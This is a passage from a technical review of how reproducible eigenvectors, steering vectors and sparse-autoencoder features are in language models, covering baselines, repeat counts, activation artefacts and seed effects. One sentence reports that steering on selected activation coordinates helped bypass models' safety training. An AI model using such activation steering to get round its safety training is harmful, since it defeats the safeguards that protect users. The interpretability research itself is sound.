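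The choice of null can change the conclusion. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* found an overlap of 0.698 between the six leading directions of models from different families. A null that shuffled the words gave an overlap of 0.025. A second null, which randomised the direction of each word's displacement vector but kept its length, gave 0.636. The lengths therefore left 0.063 of the overlap, about 9%, unexplained.

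A null that works for one method may fail for another. For one control, Li trains SAEs on random Gaussian data with the same covariance as the real activations. This is sensible for SAEs but can't be used for PCA, because data with the same covariance matrix have the same eigenvectors. A null can also be too weak. *Flag Varieties* (2026) compares subspaces within GPT-2 and Llama models with random subspaces, but warns that these account for dimension and not for the effects of training, so a model trained on a simpler task might also exceed this baseline.

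Agreement with unrelated vectors from the same model is often a more useful baseline than agreement between random vectors. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) computed directions for emotions in a speech model from half of ten speakers and compared them with directions from the other half. The direction for anger had a cosine of 0.65 with itself across the halves, but also 0.60 with surprise. The 0.65 is far above chance for random vectors, but it hardly distinguishes anger from surprise. For sadness, the cosine with itself was 0.58 higher than with the closest other emotion. A study of eigenvectors could make the same comparison with eigenvectors from prompts on another subject.

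Ratios to chance can also exaggerate reproducibility. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) recomputed a two-dimensional subspace for each category of prompt on bootstrap samples. The mean overlap was 0.69 in Llama 3 8B, 0.40 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.33 in Mistral 7B. The paper calls the subspaces highly reproducible because these overlaps are about 660 to 1,460 times those of random planes. The ratios are large mainly because random planes in thousands of dimensions barely overlap. In Mistral 7B, on average about two thirds of the squared length of a vector in one subspace lies outside the subspace it is compared with.

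Random planes are also the wrong baseline for bootstrap samples, which agree somewhat even when there is no signal. Rerunning the whole procedure on prompts with shuffled category labels would give a fairer baseline. Fernando and Guitchounts interpret similar numbers more cautiously. They compared singular directions in adjacent layers, after subtracting the identity matrix from each Jacobian, and called the overlaps small, although the highest, 0.15, was nearly ten times chance.

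### How many repeats are enough?

A vector that passes only 55% of the time would pass all five repeats in one out of 20 sets, so five passes out of five are compatible with a true pass rate as low as 55% at the usual 95% confidence level. Ten passes out of ten raise this lower limit to 74%, and raising it to 95% takes 59 passes without a failure. Saadatinia and colleagues report average cosines of 0.90 and 0.97 on two tasks, but they drew the examples only twice, so each figure comes from a single comparison between draws.

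The cosines contain more information than a count of how many pass the threshold. If the threshold is 0.9, five cosines between 0.990 and 0.995 are much better evidence of reproducibility than five just above 0.9, because a sixth repeat is unlikely to fall below the threshold when the first five are so far above it.

Comparing every pair of runs gives less evidence than the same number of independent comparisons would, because the pairs share runs. Five runs give ten pairs, and each run appears in four of them. If four runs have a cosine of 0.95 with each other and the fifth has a cosine of only 0.50 with each of them, the mean of the ten cosines is 0.77. Treating the cosines as independent gives a standard error of 0.07, which is too small because one unusual run caused all four low values.

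A delete-one-run jackknife allows for this. It leaves out each run in turn and recomputes the mean from the remaining pairs. In the example, leaving out the unusual run gives 0.95 and leaving out any other gives 0.725. The standard error is the square root of (S − 1)/S times the sum of the squared deviations of these means from their average, where S is the number of runs. Here it is 0.18, about two and a half times the naive standard error.

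In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) used this method to separate variation between documents from variation between training seeds. They trained five SAEs on a million-parameter language model that writes children's stories, and asked whether the SAEs disagree more on stories about families than on stories about animals. Their measure of disagreement can match each feature partly to several features in the other SAE, and it gives more weight to more active features.

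| Source of variation | Estimated difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only, five SAEs | 0.026 | 0.023 to 0.030 |
| Training seeds only, five SAEs | 0.026 | 0.016 to 0.037 |
| Documents and seeds, 20 SAEs | 0.026 | 0.022 to 0.031 |

With five SAEs, the standard error was 0.0018 from documents and 0.0038 from seeds. Testing more documents would have reduced only the first. The first row of the table is still correct for those five SAEs, but it understates the uncertainty about new ones. There was no clear difference in larger models either. With ten seeds each, the intervals for GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and a 33-million-parameter story model all included zero.

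The matching method also affected the result. For the same SAEs and documents, Hungarian matching gave a difference of 1.1 standard errors and nearest-neighbour matching gave 6.9. Suvorikova and colleagues caution that the methods estimate different quantities, so the larger number does not make nearest-neighbour matching the better test. Researchers should therefore choose the matching method before they see the results.

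Repeats that leave out a source of variation understate the uncertainty. In *Invariant Atoms*, all five runs for each model started from the same PCA directions, so their agreement does not show whether a different starting point would give the same result.

A null distribution also requires repeated random draws. Xu compared the effect of removing the selected attention heads with that of removing one random set of the same size from the same layers. An appendix adds eight more random sets for each of three models.

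| Model | Accuracy with all heads | First random draw | Mean of eight more draws | Range of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.1% | 36.1% | 8.0% | 0.7% to 28.3% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 0.8% to 2.0% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.8% | 6.6% | 6.7% | 3.9% to 15.6% |

One draw was representative in OLMo and OLMoE, but in Pythia it was higher than all eight others and more than four times their mean. Xu recommends at least five seeds when the effect of removing random heads is large or surprising. That rule can miss cases where the first draw looks normal. For cosines, there is little reason to use only a few draws, since generating thousands of random vectors takes almost no compute.

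### Vectors or subspaces?

An eigenvector has to reproduce if a study gives it a label. When a study only projects activations onto the span of several eigenvectors, a subspace criterion is enough, and a threshold for individual vectors could reject a usable subspace.

Scores for vectors and subspaces are on different scales. Two vectors with an absolute cosine of 0.9 have a subspace overlap of 0.81. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) measures the stability of a subspace as 1 minus the average sine of its principal angles, which would be 0.56 for the same two vectors. The angle between them would have to be less than 6 degrees to score 0.9 on that measure.

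Both scores are averages, so a study should also report the largest principal angle, which reveals whether a single direction was lost.

### Reporting only the vectors that pass

Suppose a study examines 30 components, each with an 80% chance of passing the cosine threshold in any single repeat. The chance of passing five out of five repeats is 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%, so about ten components will pass them all. If the paper reports only those ten, it will be true that every reported vector passed every repeat. If another group ran five new repeats, only about three of the ten would pass them all.

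The same selection inflates the reported cosines, because a borderline vector is more likely to appear in the paper if its repeats happened to agree well. One solution is to choose the vectors with one set of repeats and measure their stability with another. Suvorikova and colleagues similarly used half of their documents to find the ten features that contributed most to the difference between topics, then estimated those contributions on the other half.

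Resampling one dataset more often does not solve the problem. *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals* (2025) studied stability selection, which refits a regression to many resamples and keeps the predictors selected most often. In a simulation, the selection rates across bootstrap samples differed systematically from the rates across new datasets. Using subsamples instead of bootstrap samples left most of this bias.

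Dropping unstable vectors also biases the description of the model. Eigenvectors with large eigengaps are the most likely to pass the threshold, so a study of a hierarchy like Nava and Wyart's might report the broad contrasts and omit the finer ones, whose eigenvalues are nearly equal.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that SAE studies should routinely report consistency between runs alongside reconstruction. Eigenvector studies could do the same by listing the number of components examined and the cosine for each, including those below the threshold. Readers could then apply a different threshold, such as 0.95 instead of 0.9, without repeating the study.

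## Can an eigenvector pass the stability check and still mislead?

Repeating a calculation reveals only the errors that differ between repeats. Suppose a procedure always returns a direction about 60 degrees from the concept a researcher wants to measure, and new prompts turn it by only a few degrees. The cosine similarity between repeats is above 0.99, but the cosine similarity with the concept is about 0.5. More repeats or a higher threshold would not reveal the problem, because every repeat contains the same error.

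### Vectors that mostly reflect the mean

Without centring, PCA decomposes C + μμᵀ instead of the covariance matrix C, so if the mean activation μ is large, the leading eigenvector points mostly along it. Sample means also converge quickly. If the mean accounts for half of the activations' average squared length, the means of two disjoint sets of 50 prompts each have a cosine of about 0.98.

The mean does dominate in real models. *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the mean of uncentred activations in Qwen3-0.6B with their top right singular vector. The cosine similarity between the two approached 0.99 in a late layer, and they stayed closely aligned across layers and throughout training.

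The online post *understanding counterbalancing subtractions* averages GPT-2 XL's activations separately over fantasy stories, science fiction and sport, then converts each average into tokens. All three lists begin with "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive" and "immense". Each average would probably pass a split-half test, and a researcher who had computed only the fantasy average might have mistaken it for the fantasy direction.

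The signs of the loadings are a quick diagnostic. If every prompt loads on a vector with the same sign, the vector is probably an offset that all the prompts share. Cao and colleagues found that nearly all tokens had a positive cosine with the mean direction, whereas their cosines with the second singular vector had mixed signs.

### A few enormous coordinates

Centring is not always enough, because a few coordinates can be very large at some tokens and ordinary at the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports two such coordinates in Llama 2 7B. At one layer their largest values were about 2,600 and 1,500, against a median of 0.2. These massive activations appear only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

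Massive activations hardly vary with the text. The largest averaged 2,557 over 100 sequences, with a standard deviation of 141. Setting them to zero lowered Llama 2 7B's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69% to 37%, but setting them to their mean values left it at 69%. The model therefore needs them as constants and makes almost no use of their small variations. *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks* similarly describes them as implicit parameters.

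Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that one such token is enough to determine the top singular vector. Let M be the squared length of the first token's activation and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. If the activations are not centred, the largest squared singular value is at least M + αR, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other activations align with the first. It therefore makes up at least M/(M + R) of the sum of all squared singular values. In a prompt of 100 tokens whose first activation is 100 times as long as each of the others, that share is at least 99%.

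Centring barely changes this example. The first tokens make up 1% of the rows, so subtracting the mean removes 1% of their offset, and the contrast between them and all other tokens still accounts for about 99% of the variance. The leading eigenvector will capture this contrast in every prompt sample and wording. It will also do so at later training checkpoints, because in the Pythia models that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues examined, massive activations emerge around step 1,000 of 143,000 and persist.

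The simplest remedy is to leave out the affected tokens. Studies that record only the last token usually, but not always, avoid the problem. In Llama 2 7B, the last token of a one-sentence prompt may be its first full stop and so carry massive activations, while the last token of a two-sentence prompt would not. A sample that mixes the two could produce a very stable eigenvector that tracks the number of sentences.

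Rescaling the coordinates is another option. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that one to five coordinates dominated cosine similarity in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. They recommend standardising each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. PCA then uses the correlation matrix instead of the covariance matrix, and the eigenvectors of the correlation matrix depend on the choice of axes.

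Deleting the large coordinates may discard useful information. Roh, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Embracing Anisotropy*, steered models using only a selected set of these coordinates. This worked better than steering with the whole vector, both for adapting models to a subject area and for bypassing their safety training. It is safer to report the eigenvectors with and without the large coordinates.

### A method that removes the concept

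Besides the unseeded solver, bamdad found a problem in repeng that an exact solver would not fix. To get a vector for a single concept, bamdad always used the positive prompt "Tell me about oceans." and varied the negative prompt over a list of baseline words. Let p be the activation for the positive prompt and nᵢ the activation for the i-th negative prompt. The differences p − nᵢ have the mean p − n̄, which is the concept direction. PCA first subtracts this mean, leaving n̄ − nᵢ. The result doesn't depend on p, so a positive prompt about taxes would give the same vector.

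For example, suppose the positive activation is (6, 0) and the two negative ones are (1, 2) and (1, −2). The differences are (5, −2) and (5, 2), and their mean is (5, 0). Subtracting the mean leaves (0, −2) and (0, 2), so the leading eigenvector is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the concept direction.

bamdad confirmed this on a real model. At every layer, repeng's vector had an absolute cosine of 1.000 with the first principal component of the negative prompts alone. With an exact solver and a fixed data set, every repeat would return this vector perfectly. A split-half test did reveal a problem, with scores of roughly 0.1 to 0.4, compared with about 0.98 for the mean difference on the same data.

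The split-half test worked here only because there were too few baseline words to estimate their leading component reliably. Using 27 times as many words would raise a score of 0.25 to 0.9, by the rule of thumb for sampling error, but the vector would still have nothing to do with oceans. Changing the positive prompt is a more direct check, because a vector for the concept should change when the prompt does.

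bamdad's report covers only the case of a constant positive prompt. When both prompts vary, PCA can still find the concept if some pairs express it more strongly than others, because centring removes only the average strength. Using the mean difference avoids the problem entirely. Flipping the sign of a random half of the differences before PCA also works, because it brings their mean close to zero.

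### A shared starting point

Some methods search for their directions step by step, so runs that start from the same place may end close together whatever the data. This seems to explain a prominent claim that archetypal sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are much more stable than standard ones. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on image encoders and found that a standard type had a stability of only about 0.5, measured as the mean cosine between matched features from different seeds. They reported much higher stability for the archetypal SAEs they proposed, in which every decoder direction has to be a weighted average of data points.

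Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out in *Ablating Archetypes* that the archetypal SAEs all began with identical decoder directions, so the distance between any two decoders was zero before training. The software clusters the activations and uses the same cluster centres as the initial directions in every run. Different seeds changed the encoder's initial weights and the order of the training data. The ordinary SAEs in the comparison started from random directions.

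Brzozowski and Chung started an ordinary SAE from the same cluster centres to separate the effect of the constraint from that of the starting point. They tested the image encoder DINOv2, on pictures of rabbits, and the language model Pythia-160M. In the table, distance is 1 minus the mean cosine after Hungarian matching, and R² measures how well the SAE reconstructs the activations.

| SAE | Starting directions | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: R² | Pythia: distance | Pythia: R² |
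|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Random | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal | Shared centres | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary | Shared centres | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

With the same start, the ordinary SAE was more stable than the archetypal one and reconstructed the activations better. Without its constraint, the archetypal SAE gave exactly the same numbers as the last row, because the two procedures are then identical.

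A further experiment gave the archetypal SAE random starting directions and compared pairs of runs on Pythia over 50 million tokens. The average distance from each feature to its nearest neighbour in the other run fell from 0.88 to 0.35, while for ordinary SAEs it fell to 0.17. The data therefore moved paired runs of both types towards a common solution, but the archetypal constraint slowed this convergence.

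Brzozowski and Chung also found that, on uncentred data, the metric makes any method whose directions stay near the mean appear more stable than it is. The average cosine between cluster centres was 0.362 in Pythia and 0.298 in DINOv2 before centring, and close to zero in both afterwards. Fel and colleagues wrote that they had standardised their data, which would remove the mean, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the published notebook or library. They centred the data for their own experiments, so the table is unaffected.

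The evidence covers only one class of images and one layer of one small language model at default settings. When the archetypal runs on Pythia started from the same point, the distance between them stayed at zero in the 50-million-token experiment but reached 0.170 in the experiment shown in the table. The two experiments used different text, training lengths and distance measures, so the size of the constraint's effect is uncertain, though the effect of the shared start is much clearer.

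Fel and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. They could argue that starting from cluster centres is a legitimate part of their method, since the centres come from the data. But reusing one set of centres in every run is closer to fixing a solver seed. To test the defence, each run would need to compute its own centres from a fresh sample. If the resulting SAEs still agreed, the stability would come from the data.

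An exact eigenvector calculation has no starting point, so the concern about shared starting points applies instead to approximate solvers that stop early and to methods that use PCA only to initialise a search, as in *Invariant Atoms*.

### Stable directions with little effect

Even a correctly computed direction may have little effect on what the model does. Nguyen and colleagues computed steering vectors for mentioning a hint as mean differences, using three question sets separately and then combined. In Qwen 3.5 9B, the cosines between these vectors ranged from 0.30 to 0.64, far above chance. Steering with them changed how often the model mentioned the hint by about 5 percentage points on one question set and by almost nothing on the other two. They conclude that moderate alignment does not predict successful steering.

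Cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 would fail most stability thresholds, so this result does not show that a highly reproducible vector can be inert. A second comparison in the paper comes closer to showing that. Nguyen and colleagues also built one vector for each of four kinds of hint, using template answers that either acknowledged or ignored the hint. In Gemma 3 4B, the cosines between these vectors ranged from 0.81 to 0.95 at a middle layer. The average was 0.88 in both Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 12B, but steering had a reliable effect only in the 12B model. However, the researchers did not steer at the layer where they measured these cosines, and the vectors shared many questions and templates, which raises their agreement.

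Vectors can also have similar effects without being aligned. Nguyen and colleagues used gradient descent to find vectors that made the desired answers more likely. The absolute cosine between these and the mean-difference vectors for the same setting was at most 0.04, but steering with either kind worked about equally well. On one question set, all four ways of building a vector increased Gemma 3 12B's mentions of the hint by 24 to 28 percentage points.

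To a first approximation, adding a small vector v to the residual stream changes an output by gᵀv, where g is the gradient of that output with respect to the residual stream. Suppose two unit vectors each have a cosine of 0.2 with g, and their components perpendicular to g are also perpendicular to each other. Their cosine with each other is only 0.04, but they have the same first-order effect on the output. A vector can also be perfectly stable and have no first-order effect on the output, if it is perpendicular to g.

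### Checks on meaning

To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to add the vector to the residual stream, or remove the activations' component along it, and measure how the output changes. They should compare this change with the effect of random directions that disturb the activations by the same amount. When adding a vector, they can use random vectors of the same length. Removal is harder to match because a leading eigenvector might hold 20% of the variance, while a random direction at width 4,096 holds about 0.02% on average. Removing almost any high-variance direction will therefore do more damage than removing a random one. A better control changes each activation by as much as the removal did, but in a random direction. The result from Sun and colleagues shows that it also matters whether the researcher replaces the component with zero or with its mean.

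A successful intervention can still mislead if it works through a pathway that the model does not normally use. On a pronoun-choice task, Liu and Chen trained directions to change the answer in models with planted pathways. For the types of pathway visible in individual neurons, 81% to 100% of the successes depended mainly on the planted pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes showed signs of a comparable problem. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on one grammar task when Liu and Chen excluded the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal from the search. An eigenvector is less prone to this problem because it is not optimised to produce the desired answer, but steering too strongly can still push activations outside their normal range.

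A label can also be tested by prediction. If an eigenvector separates formal from casual text, a researcher should be able to predict which new prompts will have high loadings, including prompts with wordings not used in the calculation. The prompts have to be new because high-dimensional data are easy to fit. Nguyen and colleagues trained probes to detect from activations whether a model would mention the hint. The probes were perfect on their training examples, which were fewer than the dimensions, but reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.70 on new questions from the hardest set. Good prediction does not imply a causal role either. In Gemma 3 12B, steering had the smallest effect for the hint whose probe worked best on that set, although the probes' scores were all similar.

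Replacing the eigenvectors with random ones tests whether the directions matter. In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested whether rescaling the space using the covariance of the unembedding vectors helped carry concepts from one language to another within a model. They ran the procedure on 17 models and four language pairs, then repeated it with the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors. The real matrix beat a plain rotation in 50.3% of comparisons, and the one with random eigenvectors did so in 51.0%. Anyone can reproduce the real eigenvectors perfectly because they come from published weights, but they were no more useful for this purpose than random ones.

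A comparison with random directions also weakened the paper's finding that word-level concepts lie disproportionately along low-variance eigenvectors, which suggests that studies of only the leading components could miss them. Acharya and colleagues located the activation directions of 27 such concepts, including verb forms, relative to the same eigenvectors. The concepts lay disproportionately along low-variance eigenvectors in all 17 models, but random directions did too, and the effect was stronger for the concepts than for matched random directions in only 13 models.

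Another useful control is to run the same prompts through an untrained copy of the model, with random weights, and compare the loadings. If the leading eigenvector ranks the prompts in the same order in both models, it probably reflects the text or the architecture rather than something the model learned. A plausible label isn't enough to show that the eigenvector reflects learning, because automatic methods produce plausible labels even for SAE features from untrained transformers.

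### Unstable vectors from a stable subspace

Failing a stability check can also be misleading. The flower–tree and bird–fish contrasts in Nava and Wyart's word hierarchy are both real, but their eigenvalues are equal, so a solver may return an unstable mixture of the two.

Intervening on one mixture of the two contrasts would give confusing results. Suppose the contrasts are perpendicular unit vectors a and b, and the solver returns (a + b)/√2. Removing this direction from an activation equal to a leaves (a − b)/2. This halves the squared length and introduces a component along b, the contrast between birds and fish, which the activation did not have before. Removing the whole plane spanned by a and b would eliminate both contrasts without introducing that component. If the eigenvalues are close, researchers should therefore test the subspace before concluding that an unstable vector is noise.

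*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* suggests that something similar happens in SAEs. Features of a GPT-2 SAE that almost never reappeared under other seeds still spanned much the same subspace of activation space in each run. Its effective dimension was about 59% to 65% of the model's width. Two random subspaces of that size would have an overlap of around 0.6, so an overlap of 0.7 would be much weaker evidence of stability here than for a two-dimensional plane.

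## What changes when a model or a feature dictionary is trained again from another seed?

A training seed can affect the language model or the tool used to interpret it. An SAE starts from random weights, so training it twice on the activations of one fixed model can produce two different sets of features, called dictionaries. PCA has no training seed, and for a fixed model and fixed prompts it has one exact solution, provided no two eigenvalues are equal. A training seed can therefore change the eigenvectors of activations only when someone retrains the model. Retraining a model is expensive, so most of the evidence on training seeds comes from SAEs.

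### Shared and unshared coordinates

Two SAEs trained on the same model's residual stream have feature directions in the same space, so their features can be compared directly by cosine similarity. Only the order of the features is arbitrary, and one-to-one matching corrects for this.

Two separately trained models do not share internal coordinates, because rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights to match leaves every output unchanged. In most models, the per-coordinate scaling before each layer must first be folded into that layer's weights. Under a rotation R, every activation h becomes Rh, the covariance matrix C becomes RCRᵀ, and its leading eigenvector v becomes Rv, with the same eigenvalue. For a random rotation at width 4,096, the cosine between v and Rv is usually within about 0.03 of zero. Comparing their eigenvectors directly would therefore show no agreement between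 two models that compute the same function.

The loadings don't change, because (Rv)ᵀ(Rh) = vᵀh. In the earlier example of a model of width two, a 90-degree rotation turns the leading eigenvector from (0.71, 0.71) to (−0.71, 0.71), which has a cosine of 0 with the original. The same rotation turns the first prompt's centred activation from (2, 1) to (−1, 2), so its loading stays at 2.12.

Optimisers such as Adam adjust each coordinate separately, so the choice of axes may affect the trained model. But there is no reason to expect two runs that start from different random weights to use the same axis for the same purpose.

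Unlike a model trained again from another seed, a fine-tuned model inherits its coordinates from the original weights. For each of seven model families, *Invariant Atoms* trained a classifier to recognise seven kinds of change in meaning from the base model's activations, projected onto its learned directions. When the classifier was applied without retraining to a fine-tuned version of the same model, its accuracy changed by at most 0.7 percentage points.

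When a model starts from new random weights, a comparison needs something outside the model that both runs share.

| What someone trains again | What the two runs share | Meaningful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| An SAE on a fixed model | The residual stream | Cosine between feature directions |
| A fine-tuned copy of a model | Most of the residual stream's coordinates | Cosine between directions, if the fine-tuning was light |
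| An image classifier from new random weights | The input pixels | Cosine between patterns of pixels |
| A language model from new random weights | The prompts and the vocabulary | Loadings, attention patterns or token scores |

### Retraining a sparse autoencoder

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same text in the same order, varying only the random initial weights. They counted a feature as shared if one-to-one matching paired it with the same feature in the other SAE by both encoder and decoder direction, with both cosine similarities above 0.7. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their features. Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on an MLP of Pythia-160M, shared 42%.

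EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, explained in an earlier blog post that it used a threshold of 0.7 because this excluded more than 99% of the features whose encoder and decoder matchings disagreed. The average cosine was 0.72 where the matchings agreed and 0.33 where they disagreed. The threshold therefore screens out doubtful matches, but it does not ensure that two matched features have the same effect on the model. Li needed a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 to ensure that.

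The percentages are not very precise. The blog post gives 53% for the Pythia-160M SAEs, and the later paper gives 42% for what appears to be the same set-up. But the disagreement between seeds does not depend on the threshold. In a larger Pythia SAE with 131,000 features, more than 30% of the features failed even when EleutherAI dropped the cosine requirement and asked only that the two matchings agree.

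Training more SAEs turns up more matches, but slowly. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each new SAE, only about 1% would have had no match. Some features must therefore reappear in almost every SAE, while others almost never do.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* measured how often features reappear across 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2. A feature's reappearance probability is the share of the other 95 SAEs that contain a feature whose decoder vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. The study calls a feature stable if this probability is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable, with relatively few in the middle.

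The average reappearance probability was about 0.75, so two of these GPT-2 SAEs would share about 75% of their features, compared with 42% in Pythia-160M. The GPT-2 matching rule is easier to satisfy because it ignores the encoder. The GPT-2 SAEs were also half the size of the Pythia ones and read the residual stream instead of an MLP's output. Matching by nearest neighbour instead of one-to-one doesn't explain the gap, since both methods gave nearly the same matches in GPT-2.

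The type of SAE greatly affects how much changes between seeds. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each token and sets the rest to zero. An older type, the ReLU SAE, is instead trained with an L1 penalty on the total activation of all features. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate cut-off for each feature. The table gives results for the same layer of GPT-2.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
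|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Paulo and Belrose also found that ReLU SAEs were more reproducible than TopK SAEs, and cite earlier work in which ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 shared more than 90% of their features. Stability often comes with worse reconstruction, but the SAEs in the last two rows explain the same share of the variance, and the JumpReLU SAE has only a third as many unstable features as the other. A figure such as 30% therefore describes only one kind of SAE on one model.

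The effect of dictionary size is less clear. Paulo and Belrose found that larger SAEs share a smaller fraction of their features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, increasing the dictionary from about 16,000 to 66,000 features raised the share of unstable features from 6% to 47% at one layer of Pythia-160M, but lowered it from 22% to 9% at an early layer of GPT-2.

Longer training makes dictionaries from different seeds more alike, up to a point. In a small transformer that Liu studied, trained on arithmetic modulo 113, reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but the average best-match cosine between seeds took more than 1,000 epochs to level off at 0.73. A researcher who stops training when the reconstruction error is flat may therefore compare dictionaries long before their agreement levels off. In GPT-2, however, about 8% of the features were still unstable even after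 ten billion tokens of training.

Liu also trained SAEs of several sizes on Pythia-410M. With enough training, their average best-match cosine reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the chance level. These ratios are higher than the 2.44 in the small transformer, but the cosines themselves are probably lower. Pythia-410M has a width of 1,024, and the largest SAE had at most about 10,000 features, so the chance level is at most about 0.13 and the cosines are at most about 0.6.

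Agreement between SAEs can be an artefact of how they were trained. Some SAE training code periodically resets features that have stopped activating. In Liu's small transformer, these resets raised agreement between seeds to 0.888 at epoch 10, but it later fell below that of SAEs trained without resets. Sharing a seed can also raise agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They suspect this is why another team could match features between SAEs on adjacent layers. As with archetypal SAEs, the agreement may come partly from the starting point.

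### Labels for features that do not reappear

Researchers usually label SAE features automatically. One language model writes a description of the text that activates a feature, and a model then uses the description to predict which new passages activate the feature. The detection score is the accuracy of these predictions.

Features that recur across seeds have higher detection scores on average, but many features that don't recur also have convincing labels. One SAE trained by Paulo and Belrose had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a detection score of 0.865. Its match in the SAE trained from another seed had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and a vague description. Someone who had trained only the first SAE would have had no reason to doubt the feature.

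In a more extreme case, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Many features still received high detection scores, but the share of stable features collapsed. Retraining the SAE therefore revealed a problem that was not visible from the labels.

Exact PCA returns the same vectors every time, even on an untrained model, so repeating it would not expose the problem. The researcher has to change the model's weights instead.

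### Stable subspaces with unstable directions

The unstable features in GPT-2 span much the same subspace in every run, which suggests that each SAE divides up a common region differently. The researchers tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The experiment shows that crowding into a small subspace is enough to make features unstable, but the researchers acknowledge that it does not prove every unstable feature in a real model has this cause.

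*Invariant Atoms* found a similar split between directions and subspaces in larger models. For each model, the study trained 256 directions to reconstruct how activations change when a sentence's meaning changes, while responding as little as possible to rewording. For reference, it also compared each of the five runs per model with the PCA directions from which all five started. Three of the seven models illustrate the results.

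| Model | Directions: cosine between runs | Directions: cosine with the start | Subspace: similarity between runs | Subspace: similarity to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-7B | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.62 |

Gemma and Falcon have almost the same subspace similarity, but Gemma's individual directions agree much less than Falcon's. Gemma's directions agree as much as Qwen's, although the two models have different subspace similarities. Neither score predicts the other well, so a study should report both. Subspace similarity here is the average cosine of the principal angles, which is always at least as high as subspace overlap, the average squared cosine. Falcon's similarity of 0.89 corresponds to an overlap between 0.79 and 0.89, and Qwen's 0.81 to one between 0.66 and 0.81.

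The trained directions have a cosine of only about 0.3 with the starting ones, so the runs did not agree merely because they had stayed where they began. The researchers have not tested whether runs from independent starts would agree as well. Such a test looks feasible, because they used random starting directions in a separate experiment on how many directions each change in meaning needs. In the Llama model, a random start separated changes in meaning from rewording almost as well as the PCA start did (a ratio of 1.86 against 1.88), with a somewhat larger reconstruction error (0.77 against 0.73). Runs that perform similarly may still learn different directions, so the test would still be informative.

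### Eigenvectors of retrained image classifiers

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared eigenvectors between models that they had trained separately. A bilinear MLP computes two linear functions of its input x and multiplies them coordinate by coordinate, giving (Wx) ⊙ (Vx). Let w_a and v_a be the a-th rows of W and V, written as columns, and let u_a be the weight of the a-th product in the score for a given class, such as the digit 5. The score is then xᵀQx, where

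Q = ½ Σ u_a (w_a v_aᵀ + v_a w_aᵀ)

Q is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors qᵢ with real eigenvalues λᵢ, and the score equals Σ λᵢ(qᵢᵀx)². Each eigenvector is a pattern that raises or lowers the digit's score, depending on the sign of its eigenvalue. The calculation uses no prompts or images, so differences between runs come only from training.

Over five runs on the MNIST handwritten digits, the top eigenvectors had an average cosine similarity between 0.8 and 0.9, which was generally higher for larger models. These cosines correspond to angles of 37 to 26 degrees, so the vectors are clearly related, but most would fall below a stability threshold of 0.9.

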